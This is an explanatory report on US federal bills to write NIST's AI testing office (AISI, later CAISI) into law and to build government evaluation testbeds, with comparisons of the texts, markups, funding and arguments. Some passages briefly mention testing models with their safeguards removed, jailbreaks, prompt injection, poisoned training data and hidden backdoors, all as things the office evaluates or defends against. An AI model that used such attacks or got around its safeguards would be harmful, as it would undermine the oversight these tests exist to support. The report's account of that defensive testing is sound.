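# Bills to codify a voluntary federal AI testing institute and build government evaluation testbeds

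## How the US government came to test AI models by agreement

A small US federal office tests the most capable AI models, some of them before public release. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Companies provide their models by agreement, and no law requires them to do so. President Biden's administration created the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), without an act of Congress. President Trump's administration kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Since 2023, members of Congress have written several bills that would give the office a basis in law or build federal facilities for testing AI.

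### What the office tests, and why

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Broadly, testers write a set of tasks, run the model on each many times, score the results against a fixed standard and compare the score with a baseline, such as the score of an older model or a human expert. To test for cyberattack skills, they might give a model a program with a planted flaw, then count how often it finds the flaw and writes working code to exploit it. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruiting page from December 2025, lists roughly this kind of work: finding software vulnerabilities, developing exploits, and predicting and designing biological molecules.

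A testbed is the set of computers, data, secure rooms, staff and procedures that lets a government repeat such tests under controlled conditions. A realistic hacking test needs an imitation network for the model to attack, isolated from real networks. A test of weapons knowledge needs people who know the right answers, and many of the answers about nuclear weapons are secret.

That secrecy is a major reason a government might want to do the testing itself. The skill that helps a programmer find a bug also helps someone break into computer systems, and a model that can talk a student through a failed experiment might help someone grow a pathogen. AI companies test for these dangers too, but they are evaluating their own models and mostly lack access to classified information about weapons. A government also has reason to know early what hostile states and criminals will soon be able to do.

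NIST said in its May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Developers train finished models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who found a way around it.

### An agency that measures and does not regulate

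NIST is a measurement agency. It began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it still maintains the country's reference standards for quantities such as time and mass. It also writes technical guidelines, many of them on computer security. A NIST guideline does not bind a private company by itself, but it can become binding if, for example, a customer writes it into a contract or a regulator writes it into a rule. The AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's best-known work on AI before the institute existed, is also a voluntary tool, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

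NIST cannot order a company to hand over a model, postpone a release or repair a fault. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Its main example is from 2026, when the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on it, but the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The formal power belonged to NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, and not to NIST itself.

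Both administrations nonetheless had a reason to keep the work at NIST. Its director, Laurie Locascio, argued at a press briefing in February 2024 that a new technology calls for ways to measure "its capabilities, its limitations, its impacts" (NIST, 2024). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the office should stick to what NIST is good at, by which he meant standards more than tests of particular models, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. He agreed with Jay Obernolte, the California Republican leading the House effort to codify the office, that it should have a basis in statute. But Obernolte stressed the tests at the same hearing, calling them essential to a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular industries.

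### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on AI, on 30 October 2023. The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit in Britain on 1 November, according to *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023), published by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private standards body. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the department promised that the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and would develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content. It also promised "testing environments" where researchers could study emerging risks and known harms, so testbeds were part of the plan from the start.

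That release said the institute would "support the responsibilities" that Biden's order gave to the Commerce Department, wording that turned out to matter. The order never mentioned an institute. It gave the department a list of tasks, and the department created an office to carry them out. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, said on her appointment in early 2024 that those tasks would be her first priority and that she hoped to build a long-term asset for the country.

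Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The revocation removed the tasks at the top of Kelly's list but did not close the office, which existed under the department's own authority. A second Trump order that month made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

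For some months the institute's future looked doubtful. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute had no place at an AI summit in Paris early that year and had narrowly avoided major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. The article, published on 29 May, also noted that both Republicans and Democrats had considered the institute important, which is probably a large part of why it survived. Axios expected it to be renamed the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, but the name announced five days later did not include the word "safety".

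The announcement came on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. At an event the same day, reported in the Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he described the center as "a place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards". The department's statement gave the office six duties:

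- to help write security guidelines and voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- to assess American and adversary AI systems and the state of international competition;
- to look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- to develop methods and run evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, the intelligence agencies and others;
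- to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

The list drops the 2023 release's authentication of AI-generated content and its language of trust. It narrows the risks to be tested for to "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and adds a good deal about foreign competitors. The core arrangement, in which an office within NIST tests models by agreement, did not change. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written by Chris MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Obernolte likewise told the January 2026 hearing that the two versions had "many of the same functions". They were right about the testing of frontier models, but the change was a greater loss for anyone who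 valued the institute's wider concern with harm to the public.

The office now has a third name. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The policy covers the whole executive branch as far as the law permits (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026). NIST's website therefore lists the office as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with its six duties from 2025 almost word for word and "SI" in place of "AI". The order did not change the legal definition of the technology (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). CAISI is still the familiar name, and NIST's own page still uses it for the office's reports.

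### What an office can do without a statute

CAISI signs agreements with companies, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. It hires engineers, biologists and security experts for offices in Washington and San Francisco. Its publications include a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones. The White House can also assign it work without asking Congress. The AI Action Plan, which came out of Trump's January 2025 order, contained seventeen assignments for CAISI.

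CAISI has no protection if officials above it change their minds. Transformer listed three cases from the spring of 2026, none of which required a vote or a change in the law. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of the office. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website about the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. That ban either ended or had exceptions, because CAISI's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

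A president can change the office's purpose just as easily. Trump has given CAISI seventeen tasks, but he can assign new work to other agencies. His Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, asks developers to let the government examine certain new models for up to 30 days before the developers share them with other trusted partners. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order assigned the National Security Agency, the Defense Department and several other bodies to design the classified tests and the framework for this early access. NIST appears in that account only as one of several agencies working on a separate framework for companies to disclose their models.

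A statute such as the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would change some of this. The 16 June draft would require the Commerce Secretary to maintain a center at NIST, authorize a yearly budget, and write the center's duties into law so that a later secretary could not simply drop them. It would also let the secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the ordinary civil-service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, which matters because the office competes with AI companies for staff. NIST already has a similar but temporary hiring power, and the office has none of its own.

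Codification under that draft would mostly provide continuity, though the provisions would expire after five years. Obernolte argued for codification on the grounds that it is "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". The secretary would still choose the director, and the center could publish or withhold its assessments, so the draft might not have prevented any of the three episodes of spring 2026. The director would also not have "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", so the center, like CAISI today, could not compel a company to act.

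### How a bill becomes law, and how an office gets money

Lawmakers sometimes circulate a discussion draft before introducing a bill. Once a member introduces the bill in the House or the Senate, it receives a number and goes to a committee that handles the subject. Most bills get no further. If the committee takes one up, it may hold hearings and then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto.

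Small technical bills rarely become law on their own. Their sponsors try to attach them to bills Congress feels it has to pass, above all the yearly defense authorization act. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the AI Security and Innovation Act would amend, became law this way, as one division of the defense act for fiscal year 2021.

An authorization is a law that creates a programme and sets how much the government may spend on it. An agency can spend only after an appropriation, a separate law, provides money for a given fiscal year, which starts on 1 October for the federal government. Their wording distinguishes them. The draft House bill refers to sums "to be authorized to be appropriated", while the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft spending bill from November, says "the following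 sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury".

Congress can therefore authorize generous funding for a programme and then appropriate none. CAISI, by contrast, receives money, about $10 million in appropriations in 2026 by Transformer's count, although no statute creates it or sets its budget. An authorization would give CAISI's supporters a figure to cite each year when the appropriations committees divide the money, but it would not guarantee that CAISI received that amount.

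A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The bills of the 118th Congress lapsed in January 2025. Those of the 119th will lapse in early January 2027 unless they are enacted first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

The table lists the main bills to codify the office or build federal testbeds. The number of the 2026 Senate bill comes from an unofficial tracker, congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The date beside Representative Ted Lieu's bill is the date of its printed text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026).

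| Date | Bill | Chamber | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | TEST AI Act (S. 3162) | Senate | 118th |
| April 2024 | Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Senate | 118th |
| July 2024 | Department of Energy AI Act (S. 4664) | Senate | 118th |
| September 2024 | AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) | House | 118th |
| 2025 | TEST AI Act, reintroduced | Senate | 119th |
| February 2026 | Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 (S. 3952) | Senate | 119th |
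| April 2026 | American Leadership in AI Act | House | 119th |
| June 2026 | AI Security and Innovation Act | House | 119th |
| By July 2026 | Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | House | 119th |

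## The Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate, 2024 and 2026

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, have tried twice to write the office into law. They introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024 with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The same four reintroduced it in February 2026, after the country had changed presidents and the office had changed its name. The 2026 bill dropped the original's focus on safety, but most of the safety language was already gone by July 2024, when Biden was still president and Cantwell chaired the committee that handled the bill.

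That leaves three texts to compare. The December 2024 printing of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) contains two of them, the original from April and the version that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in July. The third is the 2026 bill, as published on the committee's website.

### What the center would do

The 2026 bill would add a section to the law that governs NIST. Within 90 days of enactment, NIST's director would have to establish a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices for the robust assessment of artificial intelligence systems".

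The bill lists seventeen functions for the center. The center would assess AI systems and write guidelines for developing and using them securely. It would support red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to see how it fails, and set up blue-teaming, in which reviewers look for weak points in a system's defenses and help fix them. It would publish tools to protect against tampering with the systems that train models, such as planting corrupt examples in the training data. It would also work on ways to detect and label AI-generated content, catalogue the tests that industry and universities already use, and check whether they work.

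Some of the center's other functions are clearly linked to testing, such as examining safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and giving agencies the means to evaluate AI systems themselves. The center would also take on work that has very little to do with testing, including keeping a list of occupations that need training in AI, studying weaknesses in the computer chip supply and looking at how the government might use AI against fraud.

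The bill's list of seventeen functions leaves out much of what CAISI does, including agreements with developers and evaluations of foreign models, both of which are in Lutnick's 2025 list of duties. The center could continue both because the bill's list is not exhaustive. But a later secretary could also stop both without breaking the law, which codification ought to prevent.

### How it could test a company's model

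Under the first of the bill's two routes, the center would assess AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". A model that anyone can download or query presumably counts as publicly available, so the center could test it without asking the developer, as CAISI has done with DeepSeek's models. The center would need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

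The second route is in the part of the bill on testbeds. NIST and the Energy Department would jointly run a programme giving developers of foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) "the opportunity to voluntarily test" their models. Companies selling AI agents or robots built on such models could also test theirs. No company would have to participate, but the two agencies would be legally required to run the programme, so this is the closest the bill comes to protecting the testing itself.

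The drafters guarded against compulsion in several places:

- The heading of the bill's first title begins with the word "voluntary".
- The standards for testing that the center supports must be "voluntary, consensus-based technical standards".
- NIST's director would gain no "enforcement authority that was not in effect" the day before enactment.
- Nothing in the testbed section may "require a person to disclose any information", whether or not it is a trade secret.

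The version that the committee approved in 2024 already included all four. On the day of the approval, Cantwell told her colleagues that the bill "does not include any new requirement on companies", as a recording on Dailymotion shows.

The bill sets almost no terms for testing. It does not specify how long before release a developer should hand over a model, whether testers should get a version without its safeguards, or what the developer should do about a bad result. CAISI and the companies would continue to negotiate these terms.

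It has much more detail on confidentiality. A company would decide which of its material is confidential. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, would not apply to that material, and only the company and the center could see it. The center could publish aggregated information with identifying details removed.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a clause-by-clause critique, *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024). It accepted the exemption from public disclosure as fair when companies volunteer, but asked for an exception so that the federal institute could share information that matters for national security with the Defense and Homeland Security Departments. It also worried that someone might read the rule on identifying details as a reason to withhold a model's name and version number. The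 2026 text fixes neither problem.

The testbed section makes the first problem worse. It restricts confidential material to the company and NIST, although the Energy Department would jointly run the programme and its laboratories hold the secret knowledge about nuclear weapons. Read literally, the section would bar the department's scientists from seeing anything a company had marked confidential. A company that wanted a proper test could leave the material unmarked. The restriction may be a drafting error, but the wording has remained since 2024.

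### Staff, advisers, expiry and money

The April 2024 bill would have made the institute a fairly independent body within NIST. Its director would have reported directly to the head of NIST and could have hired as many full-time employees as he or she considered appropriate, signed contracts, given grants and accepted gifts. The committee removed all of this in July 2024, and the sponsors did not restore it in 2026. The current text does not create the post of director of the center, though a later clause mentions one.

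Only one hiring provision remains. NIST has a special power to appoint up to 15 critical technical experts, and the bill would raise that limit to 30 and extend the power to the end of 2035. The Future of Life Institute read 30 as the size of the federal institute's staff and called it extremely restrictive. That seems to be a misreading, because the limit applies only to appointments under this special power. The bill neither caps nor guarantees ordinary staff.

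The center would also have to set up a consortium within 180 days, with members from universities, federal laboratories, civil society and companies of all sizes. NIST's director would consult the consortium at least four times a year and report to Congress annually on its members' contributions. NIST began recruiting for such a consortium in 2023, so the provision would mostly make an existing body permanent.

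The center would have no expiry date, an advantage over the House Science Committee's draft, whose provisions would lapse after five years. The Senate bill's testbed programme would end after seven years and its prize competitions after five.

None of the three texts authorizes a sum for the office. The only dollar figures are in the July 2024 version, which would have let NIST transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to a new nonprofit foundation supporting NIST's work in general. The 2026 bill omits that foundation. The bill would also create new costs, because NIST would normally have to reimburse the Energy Department for any national laboratory computers or experts it used for the testbeds.

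Some of the bill's supporters think money is the main problem. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, endorsed the 2026 version in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, where he noted that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the staff and funding of its U.S. counterpart. The bill would not directly address either gap.

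### The other titles

The office takes up only a small part of the bill. The testbed provisions, which resemble a separate bill, the TEST AI Act, would bring together NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. They give priority to security risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, with classified facilities where necessary, but also allow work on new materials for manufacturing. A title on international cooperation would have the government form coalitions with like-minded countries to promote American technical standards. Another would fund prizes for solving "grand challenges", such as improving chips and detecting fentanyl at the border. The White House science office would name 20 government datasets to prepare for training and evaluating AI, and Congress's auditors would report on federal rules that hold the technology back.

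### What changed between the versions

| | April 2024 | July 2024, as approved in committee | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Mission | Voluntary best practices for assessing AI, help for agencies that adopt AI, and guidelines to promote standards and innovation | Voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Same words as July 2024 |
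| "Safety" in the office's section | In the name, in research on "model safety" and in guidelines for "safe" development | In the name only | Absent |
| "Security" in the office's section | One of several qualities to measure, plus cybersecurity tools | "Reliable and secure" development, plus defenses against foreign adversaries | "Secure" development, plus new duties on cyberattacks, weapons and chip supply |
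| Testing duties | Regular evaluations of capabilities, and a voluntary test programme with seven listed tasks | Assessing systems, supporting red-teaming, and a voluntary test programme with no listed tasks | As in July 2024, plus help for agencies' own evaluations and a hackathon |
| Money for the office | No sum authorized | No sum authorized | No sum authorized |

The largest change came between April and July 2024. Under the April text, the institute would have regularly evaluated AI capabilities, developed ways for agencies to track incidents in which AI caused harm, and written guidelines to keep AI systems from violating people's rights. The voluntary test programme would have measured models for bias, looked for unexpected behavior and, where officials saw fit, published the results for a general audience. By the end of July, the bill had lost all of these provisions, as well as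 the reference to "harmful outputs" in its definition of red-teaming.

DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports that the committee had planned to consider the bill in May but pulled it from the agenda. The rewrite was probably needed to get the bill past the committee's Republicans.

The 2026 changes were smaller. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) attributes them to Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and to the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the office. The bill cites the plan by name only once, as a guide to choosing datasets, but the plan's influence is clearer in the office's duties. The bill includes four measures that the plan called for and the 2024 versions lacked: guidance to help agencies run their own evaluations, meetings on evaluation methods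 at least twice a year, minimum quality standards for scientific training data, and a hackathon to test AI systems. The bill's list of grand challenges also has a new entry on interpreting and controlling AI models, which the plan had recommended as a research topic.

In other respects, the bill had matched the plan from the start. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the 2026 bill for following the plan with its testbeds, grand challenges and public datasets. All three were already in the April 2024 bill, more than a year before the plan existed.

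The sponsors did not update every reference for the 2026 bill. One heading in the committee Democrats' announcement still described the bill as authorizing the "NIST AI Safety Institute", and the bill's title on datasets still refers to Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked 13 months earlier.

### The July 2024 markup

At the committee's meeting on 31 July 2024, Cantwell and Young offered their rewritten text as a substitute for the original. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records that the amended bill passed by voice vote. The committee held a roll call that day on another AI bill, the CREATE AI Act, which passed by 19 to 7. Because voice votes aren't counted, there is no record of how many senators opposed the Future of AI Innovation Act, but at least one senator disliked it.

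According to MeriTalk, Ted Cruz of Texas, then the committee's senior Republican, offered several amendments to cut back Biden's executive order, and the committee rejected them. It accepted another, which became section 304 of the bill. That section would have required the president, within seven days of enactment, to forbid every federal agency to adopt any policy or guidance that promoted any of 13 ideas.

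The first nine concern race and sex in general. They include the ideas that one race or sex is inherently superior to another, that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist, and that people bear responsibility for what others of their race did in the past. News coverage concentrated on these, but the last four would have mattered more for AI. Agencies could no longer have recommended:

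- designing AI systems to prevent "disparate impacts", which are worse outcomes for a protected group even where nobody intended them;
- changing the data that goes into a system for the same purpose;
- assessing a system for disparate impacts before putting it to use;
- having agencies review that data to make sure it fits their own view of bias or misinformation.

Many people who would find the first nine ideas repugnant, or at least odd for an agency to promote, regard the second and third items on this list as ordinary good practice. Under section 304, NIST could not have advised a bank to check whether its lending software turned down more black applicants. The prohibition also applied across the government, although the bill was meant to create a testing office. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a professor of data science at Brown University, argued that it would gut Biden's order, the White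 House budget office's guidance to agencies and any future federal action on AI, as IT Brew (2024) reported. He was right that the prohibition reached far beyond the institute, but he exaggerated its effect on future action, since testing a model for its ability to design weapons has nothing to do with disparate impact.

A second amendment, which the Future of Life Institute attributes to Senator Budd, a Republican, keeps China out of the proposed coalitions until the US Trade Representative finds that it has met its World Trade Organization commitments. Even then, officials would have to justify the cooperation to Congress. The institute thought this unwise because it could block technical exchanges on safety with the other main developer of advanced AI. The 2026 bill keeps the China provision and drops section 304. By then Biden's order was no longer in force and Trump's appointees ran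 the agencies, so Cruz's prohibition would presumably have had little effect.

### The supporters' letter

Two days before the markup, more than 45 companies, universities and other organizations had written to the leaders of the Senate Commerce and House Science Committees. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, organized the letter (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). The signatories included the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, and BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. The alliance was unusual because groups worried about AI safety and groups representing AI developers often want different things from Congress.

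Their main argument was that other countries were developing their own definitions, tests and standards for AI, and that without a body like the institute, the United States might have to accept them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* quotes the letter as asking Congress to authorize the institute so that it could work "confidently" on safety tools. The letter also repeated the institute's argument that customers adopt a technology sooner when they trust it.

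The Federation of American Scientists (2024) also quotes a more revealing argument, that a statute would ensure that companies of all sizes, along with other interested parties, "continue to have a voice" in developing standards. A company that expects the government to eventually write standards has an obvious interest in taking part.

### The case against the bill

Cruz objected to this. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* contains his opening statement at the markup, in which he described a cycle he called regulatory capture. He said rich AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in the government to write rules about those products, and then applaud when the government creates a new bureaucracy. He argued that the rules burden small competitors more than large companies while China catches up. He called the existential dangers "all theoretical"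 and wanted narrow laws against specific harms, such as the bill he had written with Senator Amy Klobuchar against fake explicit images of real people.

Much of Cruz's criticism misdescribes the bill. He said that the committee was taking the first steps toward "heavy-handed AI regulation", but the bill imposed no requirements and gave NIST no new enforcement power. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, had noted that the April version focused on innovation rather than regulation, and the July version was weaker still. MeriTalk quotes Cruz as saying that White House political officials and "members of big tech" would run the institute, but the bill placed it inside NIST and gave companies only an advisory role.

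The argument about capture is harder to dismiss because it applies even to voluntary standards. If large companies help to write a standard and customers come to expect it, small companies may find that they cannot sell without meeting it. The bill's broad industry support is at least consistent with this. The drafters seem to have taken the worry seriously. The 2026 bill asks Congress's auditors to consider how voluntary standards affect the ability of companies of all sizes to compete. It would also require outside fellows working on AI in the government to certify that they will not perform inherently governmental functions, and each agency's inspector general to report every year on who pays them. These provisions would expose some kinds of capture, but they would not prevent a large company from dominating a consortium meeting.

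The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, supported a testing institute but thought this one too weak. The group argued that relying on voluntary cooperation would probably limit what the testing institute could achieve, and that companies might not take part in the test programme. The bill named no leader and provided no money. The group also objected that the testing institute would be "supporting" red-teaming and "coordinating" on testbeds when it ought to do the testing itself. That is a fair reading of the section on the institute, but the testbed section would let NIST and the Energy Department run tests themselves, which the group praised.

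The bill's text answers Cruz's objection better than the opposing one. Because the bill imposes no requirements, it is poorly suited to heavy regulation, but also to testing a model whose developer doesn't want it examined.

### After the committee

The full Senate did not vote on the bill after the committee approved it. In October 2024, ITI and ARI (2024) wrote again, asking Congress to authorize the institute before the session ended and noting that committees in both chambers had approved bills to do so. The sponsors hoped to attach their bill to must-pass legislation. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, the bill was left out of that year's defense policy bill after a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, objected. Cantwell formally reported the bill to the Senate on 18 December, about two weeks before it lapsed. By then it had nine sponsors, including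 four Republicans and the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer.

The 2026 version started with the same four sponsors and a similar range of supporters, from software trade groups to the Alliance for Secure AI, which wanted Congress to pass it and then go further. As of early December 2026, the bill appears not to have had a markup, which leaves the July 2024 voice vote as the only committee vote on the proposal. Republicans won the Senate in the 2024 election, and Ted Cruz now chairs the Commerce Committee and decides which bills it takes up.

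## The House bills to codify the center, 2024 to 2026

The House Science Committee has approved two bills to codify the office, both sponsored by Jay Obernolte, one in September 2024 and one in June 2026. No member is on record as voting against either. Members argued mostly about whether the office would get enough money, and hardly about whether it should exist. Obernolte also helped write a much more ambitious draft, released in June 2026, under which the office would have helped regulate AI companies.

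### The AI Advancement and Reliability Act

The earlier bill is H.R. 9497, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*. Obernolte introduced it on 9 September 2024 with Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who led the House's AI task force with him, and with Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Republican and Democrat.

The bill would have renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The House sponsors took "safety" out of the name but, unlike the senators, kept it in the description of the work. Their bill repeatedly uses the phrase "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety."

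The center would have been more of a research body than a testing office. Its first purpose was to advance "measurement science", meaning better ways to measure how reliable and safe AI systems are. The bill required the center to support research on AI risks, consider how AI systems might endanger the economy or national security, and set up a consortium of outside advisers. It allowed the center to evaluate models but did not require it to, and it did not mention agreements with developers.

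Like the Senate bill, it gave NIST no new enforcement power. It also barred every federal, state, local and tribal agency from using information that a company had shared with NIST to regulate that company. Presumably this is because few companies would volunteer evidence that a regulator could use against them. But if testers learned of a dangerous flaw from a company's own data, no regulator could act on that data. Obernolte's later proposals all keep some version of this rule.

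The committee approved the bill by voice vote two days after he introduced it. According to DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024), the bill drew the only dissent of the day, from a cosponsor. Lofgren said the bill "significantly underfunds" NIST's work, because it authorized just $10 million, and only for fiscal year 2025. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, argued that Canada and Britain were spending far more on their institutes. She offered an amendment to delete the figure, then withdrew it. Lucas replied that the sum matched the institute's level for 2024 and that he did not want to "hand over a blank check". Lofgren also worried that a new name for the office, which has since been renamed twice, would confuse people at home and abroad.

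Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The bill placed no requirements on the companies, so they had little reason not to endorse it.

The committee vote was the bill's last action, according to the American Institute of Physics tracker, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The Congressional Budget Office finished its cost estimate, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), on 18 December, about two weeks before the bill lapsed.

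Lieu introduced the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) on 27 April 2026, with Obernolte as cosponsor. The part on the center copies the 2024 bill almost word for word, including the references to safety, the consortium and the expiry after six years. It keeps the CAISI name and authorizes $10 million for fiscal year 2027. Because the rest of this large package covers subjects ranging from explicit deepfakes to a tax credit for cybersecurity training, the House referred it to seven committees, any of which could slow it down.

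### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Obernolte introduced a new bill, H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026. It would rename the office again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the same initials. In the House Science Committee's 16 June text, the table of contents entry still has the old name, and the main section still has the heading "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability" from the 2024 bill. The word "safety" no longer appears in the text.

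The new bill focuses much more on testing than the old one. Its most important provision requires the director to set up a process for voluntary agreements with companies that develop or evaluate frontier systems. Under these agreements, the center would run classified and unclassified evaluations of risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Senate bill has no such provision. A later secretary could neglect the agreements but could not lawfully abolish the process for making them.

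The director would also have to:

- evaluate frontier systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and compare their capabilities;
- look for security flaws and malign foreign activity in AI systems;
- improve defenses against attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads;
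- help NIST's laboratories to develop voluntary standards, and find out whether developers adopt them.

The duty to evaluate American systems does not come with any power to demand them.

The bill leaves the definition of a frontier system to the director, who would have 180 days to publish one and could update it later. This seems sensible, since any definition Congress wrote in 2026 could be out of date within a year or two. It also means the center would largely decide its own scope.

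The bill would also require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director would therefore take part in discussions of disputes like the one over export controls on Anthropic's models, though the bill would not give the center a vote.

Developers would get some protections too. The director would have to consult them before publishing any standards, and would need a company's consent to make public anything it had supplied. An evaluation of an unreleased model would depend heavily on information from its developer, so the developer would probably have a good deal of say over what the public learned.

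The bill also allows, but does not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether the center should leave NIST, perhaps to become its own agency, and to recommend any "additional authority" the center should have. This provision is odd in a bill with three clauses saying it creates no regulatory power, and it suggests that the sponsors did not regard the arrangement as final.

The limit of 15 was presumably meant only for specially paid technical experts, but it applies to everyone appointed under a subsection that also covers the center's ordinary "officers and employees". Read literally, it would restrict the whole center to 15 people.

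### The June 2026 markup

The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June, as the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* records. It first adopted a substitute text from Obernolte and two Democratic amendments, all by voice vote, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*.

The bill authorized $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress had appropriated for the center for 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, the bill's sponsor, Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed and that the right figure would be clearer when the bill was ready for the floor. He also offered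 and withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on technical experts, for much the same reason.

Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who now chaired the committee, said he supported more money, but that the committee should authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He probably worried that a larger figure would lose votes later. Even so, opinion had moved a long way since 2024, when a Democrat asked for more than $10 million and the Republican chairman warned of a blank check. In 2026 a Republican asked for ten times that amount every year, and Babin promised to work on it.

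*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* presents the bill as a way to support the cybersecurity goals of Trump's AI Action Plan while China invests in AI. That framing made it easy for Republicans to support an office that the Biden administration had created.

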